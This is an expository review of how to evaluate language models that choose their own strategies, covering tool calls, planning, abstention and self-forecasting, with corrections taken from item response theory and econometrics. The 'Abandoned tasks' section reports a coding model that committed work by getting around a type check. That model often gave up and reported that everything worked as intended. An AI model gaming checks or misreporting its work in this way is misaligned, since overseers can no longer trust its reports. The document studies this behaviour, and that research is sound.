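Mistral and Llama both score 0.70 when free to choose whether to search, but Mistral leads by 0.12 when neither can search and by 0.13 when both must. They tie under free choice because Llama always searched and Mistral never did. Kitagawa's formula gives Mistral a competence term of +0.125 and a choice term of −0.125, which cancel. Selection effects can't distort this split, because each model used one strategy on every question. Forcing also doesn't seem to have disrupted either model. Mistral scored 0.70 whether it declined to search or had no search tool, and Llama scored 0.70 whether it chose to search or had to.

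Mistral is also a real case of the reversal in the invented example of Models A and B. It beat Gemma by 0.10 without search and by 0.03 with it, but scored 0.10 lower when both could choose whether to search. Based on the forced rates, Mistral's competence gains it about 0.07 relative to Gemma, and its choice not to search loses it about 0.15. The remaining 0.02 of the deficit comes from Gemma placing its searches slightly better than at random, though a difference that small could be chance.

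This comparison has two weaknesses. With 500 questions, Mistral's lead of 0.03 with search could be luck, and the two models ran in different scaffolds. Gemma's scaffold used a separate prompt to ask whether it wanted to search, while Mistral's offered the tool in the model's native format. Mistral's failure to search may therefore be due as much to the scaffold as to the model. Qwen3-30B-IT, which also used its native format, scored 0.12 higher than Mistral with a free choice, but 0.02 and 0.01 lower in the two forced conditions. Those two gaps are too small to show that Mistral was better. The evidence is strong that choice can hide a large difference in competence, but weaker that it can completely reverse one.

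The last column shows whether a model searches on the right questions, separately from how often it searches. GPT-OSS-120B searched on only 30% of questions and scored 0.72, whereas searching on a random 30% would have scored about 0.66. Its choices gave it nearly three-quarters of the benefit of searching every time. GPT-5.5 shows no sign of choosing well, but it had little to gain, because searching every time raised its score by only 0.01.

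No model scored higher with a free choice than when it had to search every time. Siegler and Lemaire, by contrast, found that people did better with a choice. A user who cares only about accuracy would do as well to require a search. Free choice still has a practical advantage for a model like GPT-5.5, which skipped two-thirds of the searches and scored only 0.01 lower.

Models that scored higher without search also tended to search on a smaller share of questions. The correlation across the seven models is about −0.49, which is weak evidence with so few models. If answering from memory counts as the harder strategy, the correlation is in the direction predicted by the claim about stronger models. But a model that knows more should also search less if it is choosing well, so the correlation doesn't suggest that stronger models take on needless difficulty.

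### The best choice in hindsight

Wu, Lee and colleagues also compare each model with an ideal that takes the better of its two forced results on every question. For GPT-5.5, the ideal scores 0.94, while the model scores 0.85 when it chooses freely. This 0.09 gap should not all be attributed to poor decisions. Wu, Lee and colleagues describe the ideal as an upper bound that relies on seeing both outcomes, which no model can do in advance. Taking the better of two noisy results also inflates the score, even when the two options are equally good.

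Suppose a model answers each question once with search and once from memory, and each answer independently has an 85% chance of being right. At least one of the two answers will be right $1 - 0.15^2$ of the time, or about 98%. The ideal score would then be 13 points higher than the model's real score, even though no policy for choosing between search and memory could raise the real score.

For any two scores $a$ and $b$ on a question, the better one is

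$$\max(a,b) = \frac{a+b}{2} + \frac{|a-b|}{2}.$$

GPT-5.5's forced scores average 0.855, so an ideal of 0.94 means that its two answers to a question differed by about 0.17 on average. Reaching the ideal would mean gaining the whole difference through better decisions. Some of that difference surely comes from useful search results, but some comes from random variation, since GPT-5.5 ran at a temperature of 1, and some perhaps from inconsistent marking.

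As a simple control, a tester could run the no-search condition twice and take the better result for each question. If that gave 0.90, more than half of the apparent loss would come from having two attempts. The tester could also run each condition several times, use some of the runs to decide which strategy suits each question, and score that decision on the rest. Luck in the first runs would have no effect on the final score.

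A model may get a fact right under one prompt and wrong under a slightly different one, and adding search results changes the prompt. The open models ran at a temperature of zero, which makes their output more repeatable but doesn't remove this sensitivity to the prompt. For GPT-OSS-120B, searching improved 44% of the answers that had scored low or middling without it and worsened 32% of those that had scored high. Wu, Lee and colleagues take the 32% as evidence that unnecessary searches do harm. Some of that decline is probably regression to the mean, since these answers were picked for their high scores. Asking the same questions again with a reworded prompt and no search results would show how much of the decline the search itself caused.

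### Calling tools too often and too rarely

Calling a tool often can help with one tool and hurt with another. Wu, Lee and colleagues also gave the open models a calculator for GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers. Llama 3.2 3B called it on 97% of the problems and got only 2% right. When the researchers counted only its earliest calls, up to a limit of 20% of the problems, and used its no-tool answers for the rest, it got 14% right. Fewer calls would have helped because the model often failed to use the calculator properly.

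Mistral rarely called the calculator and scored 51%. When a controller made it call the calculator on 43% of problems, its score fell to 43%. Rarely using tools therefore helped Mistral here, although it lowered the model's score on the search task. Its low tool use looks more like a general tendency than a judgement about each tool.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for studying when models choose to call tools. It has 2,250 test tasks in 15 settings, such as arithmetic, factual questions and predicting what code will print, plus a smaller set of tasks that need a chain of calls. The easy tasks include adding 20 and 20, and the hard ones include sums in the trillions and questions about fictional events that models can't answer without the tool. Sun and colleagues tested six Qwen3 and Llama models with instructions ranging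 from requiring tools to forbidding them.

With no particular instruction, each model made between 2,100 and 4,400 tool calls in total. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks, about two per task. Sun and colleagues conclude that models overuse tools by default. This is probably right, but some of those calls were useful, since the six models solved only 69% of the easy tasks on average when tools were unavailable.

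When told to use tools less, the models also made fewer of the calls they needed. The table shows average changes from the default, with accuracy in percentage points. The last row shows a method that decides separately for each task.

| | Accuracy on easy tasks | Accuracy on hard tasks | Accuracy on all tasks | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only if necessary" | −0.3 | −1.9 | −1.0 | −0.06 |
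| Tools are expensive, use sparingly | −6.3 | −11.1 | −8.4 | −0.46 |
| Do not use tools | −18.1 | −41.4 | −28.7 | −0.71 |
| Probe and prefilled sentence | −1.1 | −0.8 | −1.7 | −0.48 |

Asking models to call tools only if necessary changed almost nothing. Telling them that tools were expensive led them to make many fewer calls, but accuracy fell nearly three times as much per avoided call on hard tasks as on easy ones. Llama 3.3 70B, however, became slightly more accurate on easy and medium tasks and lost almost no accuracy on hard ones, possibly because many of its extra calls were repeats.

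People respond better to a similar warning. *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses* studied people who could rely on memory or use external reminders. People generally use reminders more than is optimal, and emphasising the drawbacks of reminders brought them closer to the best mix of reminders and memory.

The table also shows that telling a model not to use a tool is a poor substitute for removing it. The models averaged at least 0.9 calls per task by default, and the instruction reduced that by only 0.71, so they must still have made some calls. A tester who treated this condition as "no tool" would overestimate how well the models do unaided. Wu, Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by withholding the tool.

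For the last row, Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from each model's internal activity just before it answered whether it would fail without a tool. Given one task that the model failed unaided and one that it solved, the probe ranked the pair correctly between 89% and 96% of the time. They then started the model's response with a sentence saying either that it could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool.

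This saved about as many calls as the warning about cost, but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 8.4 for the warning. Most of the difference probably comes from making the calls on the right tasks. The comparison is therefore a useful measure of how much that can matter, although the warning may also have changed how the models worked in other ways.

The claim in the paper's title, that models already "know" when to call a tool, goes further than the evidence. The probe shows that a model's internal activity contains information about whether it will fail, but some of that information may just identify the type of task. For example, a probe that recognised requests to use an invented cipher could predict failure without detecting anything about what the model knows. The probe also worked in new settings within the same broad category, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation.

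Wu, Lee and colleagues trained a similar predictor and found that it usually beat the models' own choices when the number of searches was limited. However, their comparison put the models at a disadvantage. It counted a model's searches in the order the questions appeared until the limit ran out, so the model could not save them for the questions where they would help most. With no limit, the predictor never scored higher than searching on every question, but for two models it matched that score with about 30% fewer searches.

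Asking a model whether it needs help is also unreliable. Wu, Lee and colleagues asked models this in several ways and compared the replies with what the models did. GPT-OSS-120B mostly searched when it had said it needed help, but GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after saying it didn't.

When evaluators only have data from runs in which the model chose freely whether to use a tool, they sometimes try to measure the tool's value by comparing results with and without it. The benchmark ToolMATH, for example, reports separate accuracies for questions with and without tool calls. The selection effect also biases these figures. Suppose that half the questions are easy and a model gets 95% of them right without a tool. On the hard half, it gets 40% right alone and 60% with the tool, and it calls the tool only there. The comparison would show 95% accuracy without calls and 60% with them, which makes the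 tool look harmful, even though removing it would lower the overall score from 77.5% to 67.5%.

### Imposing a planning method

Planning is harder to control than tool use, because a model can follow the form of a required plan without following its substance. Sun and colleagues tested one such requirement by telling models to reason, before acting, about whether they needed a tool. On easy tasks, this more than halved the accuracy Qwen3-14B lost per saved call. But the same instruction lowered accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama 3.3 70B.

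The Llama models wrote that they would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call, so their decisions may have been good. A tester who saw only the scores might conclude that thinking first leads to worse choices, when the required format had kept the models from making valid calls. Experiments that force a method need to check whether the model can still carry out the rest of the task.

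De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) avoided this difficulty by using coded executors to carry out the plans. When free to choose, their model always declared the same planning method, although forcing it to plan by search gave the best results in all five baseline runs. If two methods were equally good and the runs were independent, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that one of them won all five, so the result is probably not luck. Like Mistral, the model always made the same choice, so it was not matching its method to the task.

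The coded executors make the comparison between planning methods cleaner, but the forced scores only show how well each method works when a program carries it out, not how well the model would carry it out itself. A model that is bad at carrying out searches might be right to declare another method if it had to do the work. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the same habit would be a mistake in an ordinary agent.

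Imposing a whole scaffold changes even more. Starace (2026) found that an imposed scaffold moved one model's score by up to 28 points. That is larger than most gaps between models in the search experiment, so a ranking of models can depend heavily on the scaffold. But 28 points was the largest difference found, and it probably overstates the typical one. Scaffolds can also differ in their instructions, tools and error handling, so a difference in score between two scaffolds is not necessarily due to planning.

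A tester could apply the choice/no-choice method more directly to plan granularity, for example by letting a model plan freely and then requiring plans of 5, 10 and 20 steps on every task. The tester would have to check that a five-step plan didn't hide four actions inside each step. They would also need to run each task several times, for the same reason as in the search experiment.

Caviola and colleagues' objection about short lists would still apply. If the model wrote 13-step plans when free to choose and scored higher than in any forced condition, it might be matching its plans to the tasks, or 13 steps might simply be better than 5, 10 or 20. To tell which, the tester could record how many steps the model chose for each task, shuffle those numbers among the tasks and require the model to use them. This would keep the same mix of plan lengths but remove any match between plans and tasks.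 The tester should also run a condition that requires each task's original number of steps, because being told how many steps to use could itself change the scores.

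## Tests that let the test-taker choose what to attempt

A model that can choose how to do a task can often also choose whether to do it. Some exams also let people choose which questions to answer. In *Examining the Impact of Examinee-Selected Constructed Response Items*, Patterson (2013) traces this practice back to Oxford in 1858. Wainer, Wang and Thissen (1991) point out in *How Well Can We Equate Test Forms That Are Constructed by Examinees?* that candidates who pick different questions have in effect taken different tests. Their marks may therefore not be comparable.

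### Item response theory and the missing answers

Item response theory is the standard way to compare people who answered different questions. It places the ability of each person, $\theta_i$, and the difficulty of each question, $b_j$, on the same scale. In the version used by Guo and Xu (2019), in *An IRT-based Model for Omitted and Not-reached Items*, the chance that person $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

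$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}} ,$$

where $a_j$, the discrimination, is how sharply the chance rises with ability. A person whose ability equals the difficulty of the question has a 50% chance. If $a_j$ is 1, a person one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance and a person two units above it has 88%. Someone who gets half of a hard set right therefore gets a higher ability estimate than someone who gets half of an easy set right.

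The method relies on the difficulty of each question, which it usually estimates from the answers. These estimates can be wrong when people choose their questions. In this invented example, 100 students all did equally well on the compulsory part of an exam. Half then chose question A and half chose question B. The figures in brackets, which the examiner never sees, are what students would have scored on the question they didn't choose.

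| | Correct on A | Correct on B |
|---|---|---|
| Students who chose A | 70% | (60%) |
| Students who chose B | (30%) | 70% |
| All students | (50%) | (65%) |

A is harder, but the examiner sees 70% on both questions and concludes that they are equally hard. If we swapped the 60% and the 30%, B would be harder and the examiner would see the same results, so no analysis of the visible answers can tell these cases apart.

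Bradlow and Thomas (1998), in *Item Response Theory Models Applied to Data Allowing Examinee Choice*, say that, except in extraordinary circumstances, the standard method remains valid only if people's choices meet two conditions. Once we account for the observed answers, the choices must be unrelated both to people's ability and to how they would have answered the questions they skipped. Statisticians call missing answers that break such conditions non-ignorable.

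Patterson describes a simulation by Bradlow and Thomas in which students chose one question from each pair. When they chose at random, the estimated difficulties were about right. In another version, students of above-average ability took the easier question 95% of the time and the others took the harder one 95% of the time. Easy questions then appeared easier than they were and hard ones harder, because the estimated difficulties partly reflected the ability of the students who chose each question. The estimates of the students' abilities were also wrong. Patterson doubts that weak students would nearly always pick the harder question, and simulated a milder case in which they picked at random while strong students took the easier one. The estimated difficulties still had serious errors.

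### Students who had to answer both

An examiner can find out what students would have scored on the questions they didn't choose by making them answer those too. Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993) did this in *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*. Students looked at pairs of multiple-choice chemistry questions, said which they preferred and then had to answer both. In one pair, question 12 was much harder than question 11, judging by an earlier exam where students had no choice of questions. Yet the students who preferred question 12 did better on question 11.

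Thissen and colleagues conclude that a test that offers choice can be fair only when the choice is unnecessary. To adjust marks for difficulty, an examiner has to assume that students of equal ability would do equally well on a question whether or not they chose it. If that is true, students gain nothing from choosing once the marks are adjusted.

Essay questions give students more reason to choose, because a course may have covered one topic and not another. In *Choice Among Essay Topics*, Bridgeman, Morgan and Wang (1996) had history students write on both the topic they preferred and the one they rejected. Scores were about a third of a standard deviation higher on the preferred topic, but 32% of students in American history and 29% in European history scored higher on the other one, which Bridgeman and colleagues count as a wrong choice.

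Many of these choices may have been sensible. Suppose every student was better prepared for the preferred topic, by that same third of a standard deviation, and that students' two scores had a correlation of 0.5. Luck in writing and marking would still give about 37% of them a higher score on the other essay, or somewhat fewer if ties were common. But some choices were probably mistakes. Patterson reports that the share of good choices ranged from 61% to 92% depending on the preferred topic, as we'd expect if some topics were harder and students failed to notice.

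The questions students choose carry information about their ability, but stronger students do not always choose harder ones. Patterson cites results from Maryland, where pupils in grades 3 and 5 who chose the easiest questions tended to have below-average scores. In grade 8, however, more able pupils also chose an easy question. Wang, Jin and colleagues warn in *Item response models for examinee-selected items* that more capable examinees may gain an advantage by choosing more wisely, which could mean choosing the easier question. According to Thissen and Wainer (1992), in *Choosing*, a student's choice of questions alone can measure proficiency about as reliably as marking the answers.

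Wainer and Thissen (1994), in *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, accept that an exam can include choice if the examiner also collects answers from motivated people who did not select their questions. The forced conditions of the choice/no-choice method serve the same purpose. In *Spoilt for choice*, researchers at the exam board Cambridge Assessment go further and advise against question choice unless there is a very good reason for it. Testers of language models often have such a reason, because whether a model attempts a task is part of its behavior in use.

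### The tendency to answer as a second trait

Some exams let people leave questions blank and subtract marks for wrong answers. With five options, the usual penalty is a quarter of a mark, so a blind guess gains nothing on average. A student who can rule out two options and guesses among the other three gains $\frac13 - \frac23 \times \frac14 = \frac16$ of a mark on average. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* (2025) notes that students with partial knowledge who leave questions blank tend to score lower than if they had guessed. Two students with the same knowledge can get different marks because one is more cautious.

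In 1983 the psychometrician Frederic Lord proposed treating this caution, which he called "temperament", as a trait separate from ability. Bacci and Bartolucci (2018), in *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses*, build on the idea by adding a second equation. The chance of a correct answer depends on ability $\theta$ as before, while the chance of giving any answer to question $j$ is

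$$q_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\gamma_{1j}\theta+\gamma_{2j}v-\delta_j)}} .$$

Here $v$ is the person's general willingness to answer, and $\delta_j$ is how strongly question $j$ discourages people from answering. The weights $\gamma_{1j}$ and $\gamma_{2j}$ set how much ability and willingness affect whether the person answers. If $\gamma_{1j}$ is zero for every question and willingness is unrelated to ability, blanks carry no information about ability and an examiner can ignore them. Guo and Xu instead link blanks to ability through a correlation between ability and a tendency to omit questions.

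This model handles general caution well, but it has trouble when people know which answers they don't know. It assumes that among people with the same ability and willingness to answer, those who skip a question would have done as well on it as those who answer it. A student who skips exactly the dates she has forgotten breaks that assumption, as does a language model that skips questions about names it recognises as unfamiliar. Guo and Xu add a term that lowers the modelled probability of skipping a question the person would get right, but checking the size of that term requires the answers that people didn't give. Econometric corrections such as James Heckman's, which model the choice and the result together, also need assumptions about cases nobody observed.

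A self-adapted test, such as the one in *Self-Adapted Testing*, can avoid much of the problem by having the examinee choose the difficulty of the next question before seeing it. The choice may reflect confidence or ability, but it cannot depend on whether the examinee knows the answer to that question. If the tester knows from earlier test-takers' results how hard the questions are, they can estimate the examinee's ability from the answers in the usual way. The same design would work for language models.

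### Coverage and risk

Researchers call it abstention when a language model declines to answer. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's record by its coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

For example, one model might answer 5% of questions and get 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of all questions, the first gets 4.95% right and 0.05% wrong, while the second gets 72% right and 8% wrong. These figures don't show which model is better at knowing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

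A fair comparison therefore holds coverage fixed. A tester can rank a model's answers by confidence and keep the top 80%, say, to compare its risk with that of another model that answers 80% of questions. Let $r_0$ be the error rate before any abstention and $c$ the coverage. Zhang and colleagues show that the risk is then

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}} .$$

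$G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers the method corrects, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. For example, a model that gets 40 of 100 questions wrong might decline 20, including 15 it would have got wrong. It then makes 25 errors in 80 answers, a risk of 31%. If training also corrected a net four of the 80 answers, the risk would fall to 26%.

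Zhang and colleagues used this formula to examine TruthRL, a method that trains models to abstain by rewarding right answers, penalising wrong ones and doing neither for abstentions. The original model would have got 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined wrong. A separate program that withheld the original model's least consistent answers did about as well, with 84.6% of the withheld answers wrong. But TruthRL also corrected some answers, which lowered risk by an average of 5.1 points. Its advantage came from answering better, although someone who saw only its lower error rate might have credited it with better judgement about when to abstain.

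The split works for comparing methods applied to one starting model, but not for comparing different models. If two models decline questions at random, one that is wrong 80% of the time will have a $G_{\text{dis}}$ of 80%, and one that is wrong 40% of the time will have a $G_{\text{dis}}$ of 40%.

### A forced guess after each abstention

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) first let the model answer or say "I don't know", then require a best guess on every question it declined. The guesses show which declined questions the model would have got right. They score abstention as the share of would-be errors that the model declined minus the share of would-be right answers that it declined. Random abstention scores 0 whatever the model's error rate, and perfect abstention scores 1.

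The table shows results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates. The I-CALM prompt includes principles about honesty, a request for a confidence estimate, and payoffs of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining.

| Prompt | Questions answered | Errors among those answers | Right answers, out of all questions | Right answers including forced guesses |
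|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53% | 45% | 45–48% |
| Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 23% | 48% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 36% | 45% |

Allowing the model to say "I don't know" halved its ordinary score, from 45% to 23%, although it could still answer about as many questions correctly when forced. This would have looked like a large loss of knowledge to a tester who marked abstentions as wrong. The totals with forced answers included differ by only a few points across prompts, so requiring a guess after an abstention doesn't seem to have disrupted this model much.

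The "I don't know" prompt had the lowest error rate, but its abstentions were not the best targeted. It scored 0.35 on Zong and colleagues' measure of targeting, against 0.44 for I-CALM, because the model withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. Ranking the answers by the model's stated confidence, at the same coverage as I-CALM, scored 0.48, though I-CALM did better than this ranking on average across three models.

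GPT-5 mini also did not maximise its payoff. Answering has a higher expected payoff than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 70%, but under I-CALM only 64% of the model's answers were right. Its average payoff was about 0.34 per question, when it could have received 0.40 by abstaining on every one.

### Whether models follow a stated scoring rule

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this more directly with a scoring rule that Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention $t$, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds $t$. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models, taken from different stages of training, on short factual questions.

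With $t$ at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 points, although a model following the rule should abstain more. Abstention therefore depended on the reply format and hardly at all on the reward.

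Individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question when abstaining earns 0.5 should also decline it when abstaining earns 0.9. Without the extra line, one version failed to do so on up to 40% of questions. Moon also told the models the probability that a given answer was right, so they only had to compare two numbers. They scored 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring $t$, so poor knowledge of their own abilities can't be the whole explanation.

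These models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and larger ones do somewhat better. In Kalai's own test, four leading models abstained more as $t$ rose, but when $t$ was 0.75 or 0.9, they all scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. A tester who wants a particular coverage should probably set it outside the model, by withholding answers below a confidence cut-off, although a cut-off that Moon calibrated on one set of questions worked less well on another.

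### Forecasting one's own success

To choose tasks well, a model needs some idea of whether it will succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, although the Claude models showed a trend towards making it more accurately and being less overconfident.

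In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine work contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if it solved the task and lost $1 if it failed. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, and ran 512 such sequences. Let $s$ be the share of solvable tasks that a model accepts and $f$ the share of unsolvable ones. Its expected profit per contract is then

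$$\tfrac12 (s - f) ,$$

which is half of the measure Zong and colleagues use for abstention. Accepting everything earns nothing, and so does declining everything. Perfect choices earn 50 cents.

GPT-4.1 kept accepting most contracts and made about zero profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 started out similarly but learned from its failures, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half. Its profits rose even though it became no better at ranking tasks by difficulty. A model that gives every task at least an 80% chance of success will accept all of them, so its ranking doesn't affect its choices until it becomes more selective. If it then accepts 70% of the tasks it can solve and 40% of those it can't, it will earn 15 cents per contract without having learned anything new about the tasks.

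Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates, and that the estimates were the problem. The conclusion about the estimates is well supported, because every model stayed overconfident after failing half of the tasks it could see. There is less support for the claim that the decisions were rational, because every contract had the same stakes, so almost any fixed cut-off is rational for somebody with the right attitude to risk. The models also gave an estimate alongside each decision, which may have made the two more consistent. Moon's small models, which had to compare a probability with a changing threshold, did much worse.

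In a third experiment, ten models updated their forecasts after every tool call while fixing software bugs. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and reasoning models forecast no better than the others. The first two experiments turned reasoning off, so they don't show how well models choose when they can reason first. Even the newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old.

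If models become more capable but stay equally overconfident, they will keep attempting tasks that are too hard for them, but that would not mean stronger models are more ambitious than weaker ones. Within the Claude family, the trend is instead towards choices that better fit the model's ability.

Later work suggests that training can improve these choices. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had models decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem themselves or pass it to a stronger system. They scored the decisions from 0 to 1, weighting both kinds of decision equally. Before training, Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.51 on mathematics, so larger models were again no better. Reinforcement learning raised these scores to between 0.75 and 0.80 and left the models' problem-solving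 ability about the same.

Other training methods could change the ability the model was meant to judge. When Yang and colleagues trained models simply to imitate the correct decision, the models kept on average only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Training on explanations written by a stronger model did less damage. Even so, the overall rate of attempts is a poor guide to how well a model decides what to attempt. A version of Qwen3-4B trained on such explanations chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics problems itself, almost exactly the 81.8% it could solve. Yet only 79.0% of its decisions were right, fewer than if it had attempted every problem.

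### Abandoned tasks

A model can also accept a task and then give up. Researchers tested this with Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open coding model that does not reason before acting. They asked it to add an automatic check to a small Python program, fix any type errors the check found, and commit the work (save it to the project's history). Type errors are places where the code may use the wrong kind of data. The program had 10, 51 or 258 type errors, and the model attempted each version 100 times.

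| Errors to fix | Finished honestly | Committed by getting around the check | Gave up | Gave up without editing the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 25 | 58 | 1 |
| 51 | 0 | 33 | 64 | 50 |
| 258 | 0 | 22 | 76 | 71 |

The model gave up more often when there were more errors to fix, but the bigger change was that it gave up earlier. With 10 errors, it nearly always made some repairs before giving up, while with 258 it usually installed the check, saw that the check blocked its commit and reported that everything was working as intended. Cheating did not clearly increase, but the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 19 points or more.

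The researchers then added a sentence about grading to the 258-error version. The model started genuine repairs in 1 of 100 attempts when told that only a complete solution would count, and in 41 when promised credit for each error fixed. It finished none of these repairs, and in each condition it got around the check in 12 attempts.

An ordinary pass-or-fail test would have recorded zero honest successes under both prompts, without showing whether the cause was low ability or low ambition. Low ambition was clearly part of it, since one sentence in the prompt turned many abandoned attempts into real ones. Low ability probably mattered too, because the model honestly finished only 15% of attempts even with 10 errors. Its failure to finish with 258 errors is weaker evidence of low ability, because the researchers thought the limit of 100 steps per attempt was too low for the whole repair, and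 in 18 of the partial-credit attempts the model ran out of steps while still working.

Partial credit can also mislead. One attempt received 99.6% because the type checker reported only one remaining error. That was a syntax error, which normally stops the checker before it looks for other problems, so many of the original errors may have remained. To separate ambition from ability, a tester could still promise partial credit, but allow many more steps and count only errors that were fixed without breaking the program.

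## Statistical corrections from econometrics

Economists often work with data from people who chose their own circumstances. They can see what a person earns in the job she took, but not what she would have earned in another. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, contrasts this with statistics, where work on cause and effect began with farm experiments in which experimenters could assign fertilisers to plots at random. Economists started with data shaped by people's choices and developed ways to correct for those choices. A tester who only has records of tasks whose difficulty the model chose could try the same corrections.

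### Hunters and fishermen

In 1951 the economist A. D. Roy described a village where everybody either hunts or fishes. Each villager would earn one amount by hunting and another by fishing, and chooses whichever pays more. An outsider sees only what each villager earns in the chosen occupation. According to *The Roy Model of Self-Selection* (Hotz, 2011), economists at the time treated the gap between average earnings in two occupations as what a worker would gain by switching, and Roy explained why this was wrong.

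Suppose five villagers would each earn $50 a day by hunting, while fishing would earn them $20, $40, $60, $80 and $100. The last three choose to fish and earn $80 on average, so fishing appears to pay $30 more than hunting. But if everyone fished, the average would be $60, only $10 more than hunting pays. The two hunters would lose an average of $20 a day by switching.

*The Roy Model* (Taber, 2015) shows that this sorting depends on how much skill varies in each occupation and how closely the two skills are correlated. If good fishermen were also good hunters, but skill affected earnings more in fishing, the best hunters would choose to fish. Only the worst hunters would hunt, and their earnings would understate what the village as a whole could earn by hunting.

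We can replace the villagers with tasks and the occupations with strategies. Each task has one result with a coarse plan and another with a fine plan, but the tester sees only one. Model B, for example, saved its fine plans for hard tasks, so they succeeded 60% of the time instead of the 67% they would have reached across all tasks.

Hotz describes the same pattern in migration. A country with small pay differences attracts workers with below-average skills, provided that both countries value similar skills. Fine plans likewise shrink the gap in B's success between easy and hard tasks, from 50 points to 35, because they add 20 points on hard tasks and only 5 on easy ones. If a fine plan used extra tokens worth 10 points of success, B would do best to use fine plans only on hard tasks. A strategy that mainly helps with hard tasks will therefore tend to look worse in free-choice data than it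 is.

### Heckman's correction

Roy's villagers always choose correctly, which is a strong assumption to make about a language model. James Heckman's correction requires only that the analyst can describe how the choice and the result are related. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1977; journal version 1979) applied the correction to women's wages, which economists could observe only for women who had jobs.

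To see how it works, imagine that a grader gives each answer a quality mark. The first equation describes the mark $y$ that a model would get on a task by using the hard strategy:

$$y = \mu + \varepsilon .$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's average mark if it used the hard strategy on every task, which is what a tester wants to know. The error $\varepsilon$ is how far the mark on this task is from that average, and it has standard deviation $\sigma$. The second equation describes the choice. The model picks the hard strategy when

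$$g + u > 0 ,$$

where $g$ is its general inclination towards the strategy and $u$ stands for unobserved influences on this particular choice. Heckman's standard version assumes that $\varepsilon$ and $u$ follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curve, with a correlation of $\rho$. The correlation is positive if the model tends to pick the hard strategy where it will do well, and negative if it saves the strategy for tasks that go badly.

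With $u$ scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, we can split the error into a part that moves with $u$ and a part $\xi$ that is unrelated to it:

$$\varepsilon = \rho\sigma u + \xi .$$

The tester sees a mark for the hard strategy only when $u$ is greater than $-g$. The average of $u$ in those cases is

$$\lambda(g) = \frac{\phi(g)}{\Phi(g)} ,$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the bell curve at $g$ and $\Phi$ is the area to its left, which is also the share of tasks on which the model picks the strategy. Econometricians call $\lambda$ the inverse Mills ratio. Since $\xi$ averages to zero, the average mark among the chosen cases is

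$$\mu + \rho\sigma\lambda(g) .$$

The added term is the selection effect. It is zero if the model's choice is unrelated to the result, and it shrinks to zero as the share of tasks on which the model uses the strategy rises to 100%.

The table shows the size of the effect when $\rho\sigma$ is 0.5, for three models that would each average 5.00 marks if they always used the hard strategy.

| Share of tasks on which the model picks the hard strategy | $\lambda$ | Mean error among chosen cases | Average mark the tester sees |
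|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.35 | 0.17 | 5.17 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 5.40 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 0.70 | 5.70 |

The models are equally good, but the one that picks the hard strategy least often appears to be the best at it. An analyst who used these averages in the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition would wrongly attribute the differences to competence. If stronger models choose hard strategies more often, the effect could hide their greater competence. A model that is half a mark better but picks the strategy 80% of the time would average 5.67, just below the 5.70 of the weaker model that picks it 20% of the time.

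If $\rho\sigma$ were −0.5, the order would reverse, and the choosiest model would look worst. Two models may also choose differently, so an analyst can't assume they share a value of $\rho\sigma$.

The correction takes two steps. The analyst first uses a probit to predict the choice from known features of each task, and calculates $\lambda$ for every task. The analyst then regresses the marks on the task features and $\lambda$, using only the chosen cases. The coefficient on $\lambda$ estimates $\rho\sigma$.

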